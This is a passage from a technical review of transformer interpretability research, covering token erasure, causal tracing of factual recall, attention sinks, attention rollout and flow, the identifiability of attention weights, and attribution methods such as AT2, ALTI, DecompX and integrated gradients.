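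On 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences this method found for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but it found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, perhaps because its larger vocabulary splits fewer words into multiple tokens. Erasure is thus clear on average but identifies individual units poorly.

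### Why BERT's tokens seem to survive

Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer. This does not necessarily contradict token erasure, because the two experiments used different tests, types of token and models.

Feucht and colleagues' test was harder because their probes had to choose from the full vocabulary instead of the tokens of one input. But that can't be the whole explanation, since BERT's output layer also chooses from a full vocabulary and still returned 94% of the words in Elazar and colleagues' test.

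The BERT figures are also averages over all tokens, whereas erasure is strongest at the ends of words and names. If such endings made up 5% of the tokens, BERT could erase all of them and still score 95%. So the averages don't show whether similar erasure happens in BERT.

For ordinary tokens, the training objective probably matters most, since BERT's training rewards keeping the current word, while a decoder is trained to predict the next one. On ordinary text, Feucht and colleagues' probes of Llama-2-7b gradually got worse at identifying the current token in later layers and better at identifying the next one. But the training objective can't explain why accuracy on the current token drops so much more sharply at the end of a name than elsewhere in the same model, so the type of token must matter there.

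A direct test would be to train the same full-vocabulary probe on BERT and on a decoder of similar size, and to report the results separately for the last tokens of multi-token words.

### Facts about a named subject

Decoders also gather facts about a subject at the end of its name. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) showed this with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

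In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. They then repeat the corrupted run but replace one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, that state contained something required for the prediction.

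Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability after restoring state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Last-layer states at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

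Causal tracing shows that a state is enough to restore part of an answer, but not how the information gets from that state to the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that step with attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity in several layers at a time, so that the last position of the prompt could not attend to the subject's tokens in those layers.

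Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention from the prompt's last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. They then left only one of the subject's positions open. In GPT-2, the prediction was usually preserved if this was the subject's last position, but otherwise its probability fell by 50–100%. In earlier layers, the prompt's last position drew on the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by" in "Beats Music is owned by".

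Geva and colleagues examined the hidden state at the end of a name by using the model's output matrix to convert it into a ranking of vocabulary items. For "Iron Man", the top items in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". They compared the top 50 items for each subject with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. In the upper layers, close to half of the items matched, far more than at the other positions they tested.

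Geva and colleagues call this "subject enrichment". Much of the added content can't have come from other words in the prompt, because "Marvel" and "Stark" don't appear there. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward steps at this position reduced the match rate by about 88%, while doing the same with attention reduced it by less than 30%. So the feed-forward steps seem to supply facts the model learned in training. Measures that divide a hidden state among the input tokens have to attribute these facts to some token, even though that token only prompted the model to retrieve them.

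Later work suggests that the position, the end of the subject, is more consistent across models than the mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, feed-forward outputs at that position had a much larger effect than attention outputs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that early attention has a strong effect there in GPT-J, probably because it joins the parts of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more there than the feed-forward steps.

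*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an early effect at the last subject token in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Such models can usually draw on both earlier and later positions. If these four can, the one-way attention of decoders isn't the only reason information gathers at the end of a name.

### Summaries at punctuation

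Commas and full stops can hold information about the text before them. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested this with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model, Pythia-2.8b, should assign a higher probability to "excited" or "nervous" depending on whether John loves or hates parties.

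Tigges and colleagues replaced the vectors that attention reads at certain positions with those from a story with the opposite feelings. They kept the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift away from the altered positions. Replacing whole phrases, including their commas (such as "John hates parties,"), reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing only the words before them (38%).

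Full stops mattered more when the feelings were further from the end of the story. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each phrase, and compared the effect of replacing the full stop with that of replacing the phrase before it:

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of full stop ÷ effect of phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no added text, the full stop had less than a third of the phrase's effect, but in the other test the commas had almost the same effect as the words. How much a model relies on punctuation therefore seems to depend on how the text is written. The stories are also artificial, and 22 tokens is a short distance for current models.

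Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative sentiment. Accuracy fell to 62% when they removed it at every token and to 82% when they removed it only at commas, so the commas accounted for nearly half of the drop. Removing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

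Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma with an average comma state lowered performance by 19 points, and removing only sentiment lowered it by 18. Almost all the information at the commas that was useful for this task therefore seems to have been sentiment.

The sentiment represented at a word can also change between layers. Tigges and colleagues looked at negated words in GPT-2 small, such as "fail" in "You never fail". In the first layer, the state at "fail" was on the negative side of the sentiment direction, but by layer 10 it had moved to the positive side. Sentiment flipped in 78–100% of 27 such examples, depending on how they calculated the direction. Reading the late state as simply "fail" would therefore get its sentiment backwards.

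### Attention sinks and background patches

Some positions, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention even though their content seems to have little to do with the output. The first token is an attention sink in many decoders.

Geva and colleagues found that preventing the last position from attending to the first position often considerably reduced the answer's probability, regardless of which token was there. In their main experiment, blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60% when they also blocked the first position, but by up to 40% when they left it open. Part of the larger reduction therefore came from blocking the first position, not the subject.

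Another of their results suggests that the first position doesn't supply the answer itself. They checked how often the answer was the top vocabulary item for the attention output at the prompt's last position in at least one layer. In GPT-2, this happened for 68.2% of prompts normally, for 32.9% when the last position could attend only to itself, and for none when it could attend only to the first position.

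Blocking the first position can still do damage because attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and two other tokens 0.1 each, and the first token's value vector is close to zero. The head then adds very little to the hidden state. If a researcher blocks the first token, the other two weights rise to 0.5 each, and the head's output becomes about five times as large. The prediction may then change because the head has added too much, even though the first token had no useful information. This would fit Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that sinks help a model avoid mixing its tokens too much.

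A related pattern appears in transformers that process images, whose tokens are small square patches of the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet and colleagues, 2023) found that some patches in plain background areas develop unusually long vectors. These vectors contain less information than others about their own patch, but more about the image as a whole. The model seems to reuse positions whose own content is dispensable. Adding a few spare tokens, called registers, made the long vectors disappear from the patches, and the registers took over their role.

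Patches in these models attend in every direction, so a background patch can store information about the whole input in this way, unlike a decoder's first token. In either kind of model, a method that scores positions could highlight one that has little to do with the answer, such as the first word or a patch of empty sky.

### Reading a decision off a word's position

Suppose a researcher tests whether "hates" made Pythia-2.8b predict "nervous" for John by overwriting the hidden state at "hates" in a late layer. The prediction could stay the same even if the word mattered, because the comma may already hold the sentiment by that layer, and overwriting the state at "hates" then doesn't change copies at other positions. Tigges and colleagues found that some attention heads had also copied the sentiment to the second "John" and to "feels".

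The state at the comma holds the sentiment only because "hates" came before it. Overwriting that state might change the prediction, but we couldn't infer from this that the comma itself was the reason for the prediction. Similarly, restoring the state at the end of "The Space Needle" can bring back "Seattle", but that state depends on the whole name, so we can't infer from the result how much "Needle" mattered by itself.

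A researcher can test the word's effect by changing "hates" to "loves" in the input and rerunning the whole model. The change reaches every position that draws on the word, including the comma. Overwriting single states can still show the route the information took, if the researcher repeats it at several positions and layers. Looking only at the last token of each name would miss some cases, since Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may already recognise the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

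## Do attention weights show which input words were used?

Attention weights don't directly show which input words a model used. After the first layer, they connect hidden states that already mix several words. On long inputs, many different sets of weights would also give a head exactly the same output. The weights are still useful evidence, and some recent methods get good results by using experiments to learn which heads to rely on.

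### From positions back to words

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to convert the weights between positions into shares of the input words. Rollout averages each layer's attention weights over the heads, gives the residual connection equal weight, and multiplies the resulting tables together:

$$R_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I, \qquad \text{rollout}_l = R_l\,R_{l-1}\cdots R_1$$

In the earlier three-token example, the third position's attention weights were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which became (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) after averaging with the residual connection. Suppose the model is a decoder with two such layers. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0). If the second position splits its attention equally between the first token and itself, its row is (0.25, 0.75, 0) after the same averaging.

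After the first layer, the third position holds 60% of its own word. In the second layer, it again takes 10% from position 1, 30% from position 2 and 60% from itself, but positions 2 and 3 now hold mixtures:

$$0.1\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.3\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.6\,(0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.235,\ 0.405,\ 0.36)$$

The second word now has the largest share, although neither layer alone gave it more than 30%. Information from it reached the third position both directly and through that position's earlier state.

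Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. It calculates the maximum flow between a hidden state and each input token, and a route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the example, the routes to the first token can carry 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, for a total of 0.45. The totals for the second and third tokens are both 0.6. These totals add up to more than 1 because the method calculates the flow for each token separately.

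Flow thus gives the words equal scores, while rollout scores the second word higher. Abnar and Zuidema also found that flow spread its scores more evenly over the most attended tokens in a trained model. Flow is also much slower on long texts, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

### Comparing attention with ablation

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The model has six layers and is 96% accurate. To estimate each token's influence, they replaced it with a symbol for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores at the CLS position:

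| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did well in the first layer, where the weights still refer to single words, and badly in the middle of the network. In the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention, but hardly better than the raw weights from layer 1. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

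The low first-layer score for rollout looks odd, because rollout differs from raw attention there only by the residual connection, which raises the CLS token's share and leaves the order of all the other tokens unchanged. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from the rank of the CLS token, which suggests that the comparison is quite sensitive to how one treats that token.

The verb task is also an easy case, since one word, the subject, should decide the answer. On BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The two new methods were slightly better, but all three were poor indicators of which words the prediction was sensitive to.

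### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the size of the value vectors and relies on an assumed weight for the residual connection. Both can change which word gets the largest share. Suppose again that the vectors attention brings in are a quarter as long as the vectors on the residual connection. The second position's row becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0) and the third's (0.04, 0.12, 0.84). After two layers, the three words' shares at the third position are about 9%, 21% and 71%, so the position's own word contributes the most.

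The attention weights are the same in both versions of the example. BERT is closer to the second version, since its residual vectors are much longer than the vectors attention adds, according to norm-based analysis. Rollout therefore overestimates the mixing in BERT.

The feed-forward step can amplify one word's part of a mixture and suppress another's. Rollout also leaves out this step and treats the proportions as fixed.

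Abnar and Zuidema mention a further problem with rollout in decoders. It increasingly favours the start of the text, because the first position takes in nothing from other positions, while later positions can draw on it in every layer. If the three-token example had twelve identical layers instead of two, the third position's shares would be 94% for the first token, 6% for the second and 0.2% for its own, even though it never gave the first position an attention weight of more than 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each position can draw on.

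### Different weights, same output

Even in the first layer, where weights do refer to words, the same output can come from different weights. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2$$

and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2. The difference between the two sets is (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), which adds nothing to the output and leaves the sum of the weights at 1. We can add any multiple of it as long as no weight becomes negative. The second token's weight could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the output would still be 2.

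Brunner and colleagues show that this happens in any attention head if the input is long enough. Write $t_j$ for the vector that token $j$ supplies, after the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. A change $\beta$ in the weights has no effect on the output if

$$\sum_j \beta_j\, t_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \beta_j = 0$$

The first condition, that $\beta$ lies in the null space, amounts to at most $d_v$ equations because the vectors $t_j$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. The second condition adds one more equation. The $n$ tokens give $n$ unknowns, so the weights can change freely in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. In the example, that is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

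The new weights must also not be negative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is always allowed. But if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the other weights are close to zero, and the allowed steps may be very small.

In BERT-Base, $d_v$ is 64, so any input of 66 or more tokens has alternative attention weights that produce the same output. For a 512-token input, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output. Below 66 tokens, the weights are normally unique. The sentence pairs in Brunner and colleagues' token identifiability test average 58 tokens, so the null-space argument doesn't apply to most of them.

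### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. They find this part by projecting the weights onto the null space, then subtract it from the original weights. They call the remainder effective attention.

For the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. Brunner and colleagues chose this version because it separates exactly the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that doesn't.

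"On Identifiability in Transformers" (Brunner et al., 2020) compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. In an earlier study of the same data, Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that attention to the separator token peaks in the middle layers. This peak disappears in effective attention, as does a peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12.

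Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator often supplies a very short vector, so even a large attention weight on that vector has little effect.

Removing such weights can also make other links easier to see. In one layer-4 head, most raw attention went to CLS, the separator and nearby words. After the correction, the strongest link between distant words was from the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warn against reading too much into this single example.

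Effective attention depends only on the head's output and the vectors $t_j$, so it is the same for any weights that produce that output. In the example, the third token gets the most effective attention only because it has the largest value.

Effective attention can also be the wrong measure of influence. If the first token's value rises from 1 to 2 and the weights stay the same, the output rises by 0.2 with the first set of weights and by 0.4 with the second. Effective attention would predict a rise of 0.14 in both cases. The two sets of weights give the same output for this input, but not if a word changes. Because different weights can give the same output, we can't infer the weights from the output, but the ones the model computed may still be meaningful.

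### Could the head have produced those weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues' proof leaves out how a head calculates its weights. The proof starts from the value vectors and identifies which weights would give the same output. But a head calculates its weights from queries and keys, and it can't produce every set of weights that way.

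The length of the key vectors, $d_k$, limits which tables of attention scores a head can produce. The table is the product of the head's queries and keys, so its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, is at most $d_k$. With the usual 64 numbers per key, a head reading 100 tokens can't produce a score table of rank 100.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much this matters with a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights. Each set would have required a score table with a rank equal to the number of tokens. The head could not have produced any of them, because its score tables have a rank of at most 64.

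A rough count supports the objection. If the keys are fixed, a position can change its weights only through its query, which has 64 numbers, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions. That generally leaves no free directions, however long the input is. Letting the keys change as well gives more freedom, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights are still not guaranteed to be unique. They constructed their alternative weights at random, so their test shows that the model can't produce typical alternatives, but it doesn't rule out all of them.

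The paper also proposes two remedies. Shorter key vectors restrict the possible weights further, and longer value vectors shrink the null space. With value vectors of 512 numbers, the weights stayed unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy on ten text classification datasets. On the film reviews, an ordinary model was 80.3% accurate with 64-number keys and 88.4% accurate with single-number keys. But these were one-layer models doing fairly simple tasks, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

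### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether one can explain a prediction by highlighting the words with the largest weights, which is a more practical version of the same problem. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that one can't. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention step that combined the hidden states into one vector.

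Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement. On posts from two newsgroups, it was 0.05 to 0.14. The correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews was 0.37, but rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network had mixed the words before the attention step. If so, the problem with later transformer layers also occurs in models with only one attention step.

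Next, they changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", but the prediction stayed the same with alternative weights that favoured "was". Shuffling the weights at random changed the model's output for this review by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. For many other texts too, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. An exception was medical notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words, such as a diagnosis, probably decide the answer.

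Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Alternatives are very easy to find this way. A film review has 179 tokens on average, each with its own attention weight. The weights must sum to one, and a yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number, so the weights can vary in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

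They therefore trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then tested both models' weights as guides for a simpler network that sees each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

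| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best guide on every task, and the adversarial weights were usually much worse. The original weights are therefore clearly not arbitrary, and they pick out informative words. But a word like "awful" helps any network recognise a negative review, so this test doesn't show that the original model relied on those words for a given prediction.

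They also found that some tasks hardly need attention. When they forced the original kind of model to weight all hidden states equally, its score on business and world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. We can't learn much from alternative weights on a task where the weights make so little difference.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found models with similar predictions and different weights, and they caution against treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision. How easy such models are to find seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

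### Attention in large decoders

The 2019 experiments used models with one attention step, while a current decoder may have a thousand or more attention heads. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared attention with ablation in several such decoders. They gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

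Attention patterns were very similar across five open models. For the median pair, one model's average attention explained 90.4% of the variation in the other's. But it explained only 0.5% of the variation in the other model's ablation effects, and attention rollout explained 0.3%.

These figures compare one model's attention with another model's ablation effects, so they don't directly show how well attention predicts ablation effects within a single model. But if the two models' attention agrees this closely, and the first model's attention explains only 0.5% of the second's ablation effects, then the second model's own attention can explain at most about 14% of them.

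Part of the reason may be that the effects can be negative, while attention weights can't. Chlenski and colleagues define a sentence's effect as positive if it supports "yes" and negative if it supports "no". Even attention weights that matched the size of every effect perfectly could therefore have a correlation near zero with the signed effects. The result shows that attention weights don't indicate which answer a sentence supports, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can identify the sentences that mattered.

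Averaging over heads is another likely reason. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-Mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head in layer 19 attended mainly to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest for what looks like an arbitrary token.

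Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score for a part of the text $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_i^{lh}$$

where $a_i^{lh}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to that part while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient for the head. Suppose one head gives sentences A and B weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Their averages are equal. If removing A changes the answer and removing B doesn't, and the same pattern holds in many other texts, training will give the first head a large coefficient and the second a coefficient near zero.

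To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each. In every run, they blocked all attention to a random set of about half the tokens and recorded the probability of the original answer. Each model needs these 64,000 runs only once. Scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by checking how well its scores predicted the effects of removing words or sentences. AT2 did about as well as a method that runs many ablations for every new answer, and consistently beat gradients and average attention. On Phi-3.5-Mini, average attention did quite poorly, while AT2 still worked well. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

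AT2 can work even though a layer-19 head attends to mixtures. Most mixing is local, at least in BERT, so a position often still represents roughly the right part of the text, especially when the goal is only to identify a sentence. Training also lets AT2 ignore heads whose attention goes to sinks or to positions that have little effect.

AT2 could still miss information that has moved further. If the model copies a fact from one sentence to a later one and reads it there, the heads that write the answer attend to the later sentence. The earlier sentence might then get a low attention score, even though removing it would change the answer. Good average results don't rule out such errors in individual cases.

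*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. It records each head's average attention from each stretch of reasoning to each image region, and trains an estimator to predict from these averages what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the estimator receives 1,152 numbers per region. It is trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want to trace.

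## Which methods trace an output to input words through mixed layers?

Several methods can trace an output through a transformer's layers to its input words, and the best predict reasonably well what happens when someone removes a word or sentence. Decomposition methods split every hidden state into one part per input word and carry the parts forward to the output. Propagation methods start at the output and work back layer by layer, dividing it among the input words. Intervention methods change or remove something and measure the effect. But when the effect of one word depends on another, no method can give each word a share that is right for every purpose.

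### Carrying each word's part forward

ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the overall scheme of attention rollout but replaces the attention weights with a better measure of what each position adds. As in Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based analysis, the result of an attention step at position $i$ is a sum $y_i$ of one vector $T_i(x_j)$ from each position $j$, plus some constant terms. ALTI scores each vector by how close it lies to the sum:

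$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1)}$$

The norm here is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few dimensions in these models have very large values, which would dominate the usual straight-line distance.

Suppose three positions supply the vectors (5, 1), (−3, 0) and (1, 2), which sum to (3, 3). The sum has an L1 norm of 6, and the three vectors lie at L1 distances of 4, 9 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 2, −3 and 3. The negative value counts as zero, so the shares are 40%, 0% and 60%. Shares proportional to the vectors' Euclidean lengths would have been 49%, 29% and 22%.

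The second vector gets a score of zero because it points away from the sum. That score is debatable, since the sum would have been (6, 3) without this vector. ALTI has no negative scores, so it can't show that one word counteracted the others.

ALTI then multiplies the tables of shares from all layers, as rollout does. For a text classifier, the row for the CLS position gives each word's score. Ferrando and colleagues tested these scores on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class, which is called comprehensiveness. They also kept only the highest-scoring tokens and measured the drop again, which is called sufficiency. A good method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For BERT, the results were:

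| Comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Singular or plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

Integrated gradients, a propagation method, did best on average among the gradient methods tested. The scores look low partly because the formula, as printed, divides by six although only four of the levels remove anything, so comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.67.

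Much of ALTI's advantage over earlier vector-based scores comes from taking the vectors' direction into account. When Ferrando and colleagues used straight-line distance to make the comparison fair, ALTI scored 0.300 for comprehensiveness on the short reviews, compared with 0.134 for vector lengths alone.

ALTI also picked more similar words than gradient methods did across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points. This is weaker evidence for ALTI, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, and a method that always picked the longest words would be perfectly consistent.

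ALTI leaves out the feed-forward step and the classifier, so its scores are the same whichever class one wants to explain. It also reduces each vector to a single share before the next layer. In the earlier example with "Paris" and "France", a layer that read only the last two numbers of the hidden state got nothing from "Paris". Multiplying shares would still give "Paris" some credit, because a share doesn't show which numbers a word supplied.

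Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. They write every hidden state as a sum with one part for each input token $k$:

$$x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^l$$

Each step of the model then acts on the parts separately. This is straightforward for attention, once its weights are known, and for the residual connection. The feed-forward step is harder because of its activation function $f$, which isn't linear. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero that gives the right output for the actual input. The slope for each number $z$ is

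$$\theta = \frac{f(z)}{z}$$

and every token's part of $z$ gets multiplied by the same slope, so the parts still add up to the correct output.

DecompX can miss a word whose effect is to switch an activation off. Suppose $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, and $z = 2$ consists of 5 from one word and −3 from another. The slope is 1, so the words keep their parts of 5 and −3. If the parts are 3 and −5 instead, then $z = -2$, the output is 0, and both words get zero. But the second word did affect the output, which would have been 3 without it.

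Finally, the classifier turns each part into a positive or negative contribution to each class. The method also divides the bias terms among the tokens, so the contributions to a class add up to the model's score for that class.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT with four classification datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask symbol and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over different masking rates:

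| | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |

DecompX did best on all four. When the model was given only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy on the film reviews fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. The drop was 7.34 points with the next-best vector method's ranking and 15.6 with the best gradient method's.

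Some of DecompX's advantage over ALTI probably comes from the signs of its scores. Masking words by their DecompX scores lowered average accuracy on the film reviews to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. That makes sense if the masking removed words that supported the predicted class and left words that counted against it. ALTI's scores have no signs, so masking by ALTI removes both kinds. Leaving out the classifier, which supplies the signs, also hurt DecompX more than leaving out any other component.

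Carrying whole vectors also helps, so signs don't explain everything. Even without the classifier, the bias terms and the feed-forward step, DecompX beat a rollout method based on vector lengths.

DecompX also needs a million vectors in every layer for a text of 1,000 tokens, one for each pair of positions. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate even GPT-2. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so if a word matters only because it makes a head attend to another word, DecompX attributes its effect to the other word.

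### Dividing the output among the words

Propagation methods avoid storing a vector for every pair of positions by working backwards from a single number, such as the score of one class. The simplest is gradient times input. It multiplies each number in a token's input vector by the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to that number, then adds up the results:

$$R_i = \sum_d x_{id}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{id}}$$

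This is exact for a linear function. If $f = 2a + 3b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the scores are 2 and 6, which add up to the output of 8.

Transformers aren't linear, and normalisation makes gradient times input especially unreliable. Summed over a whole vector, gradient times input measures the effect of scaling that vector, which normalisation cancels. The scores at a normalisation step therefore add up to almost zero, whatever the vector contributed.

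A second problem is the one that also affects Hidden Token Attribution: the gradient can be tiny even when a large change would matter. Integrated gradients addresses it by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a comparison input $x'$, called the baseline, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

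In the earlier example of a feature that works like a switch, the gradient averaged over the path from 0 to 1 is almost exactly 1, which matches the change in the feature. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, one computes the gradient at a limited number of points. Ferrando and colleagues used 100, with mask symbols as the baseline. The drawback is that most points on the path are blends of a real word and a mask symbol, which did not occur in the model's training.

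Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons in each layer, using rules that conserve relevance, so the scores in every layer have the same total. In a linear step, each input gets a share of a neuron's relevance in proportion to what it added to that neuron. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs added 3 and 2, they get 6 and 4.

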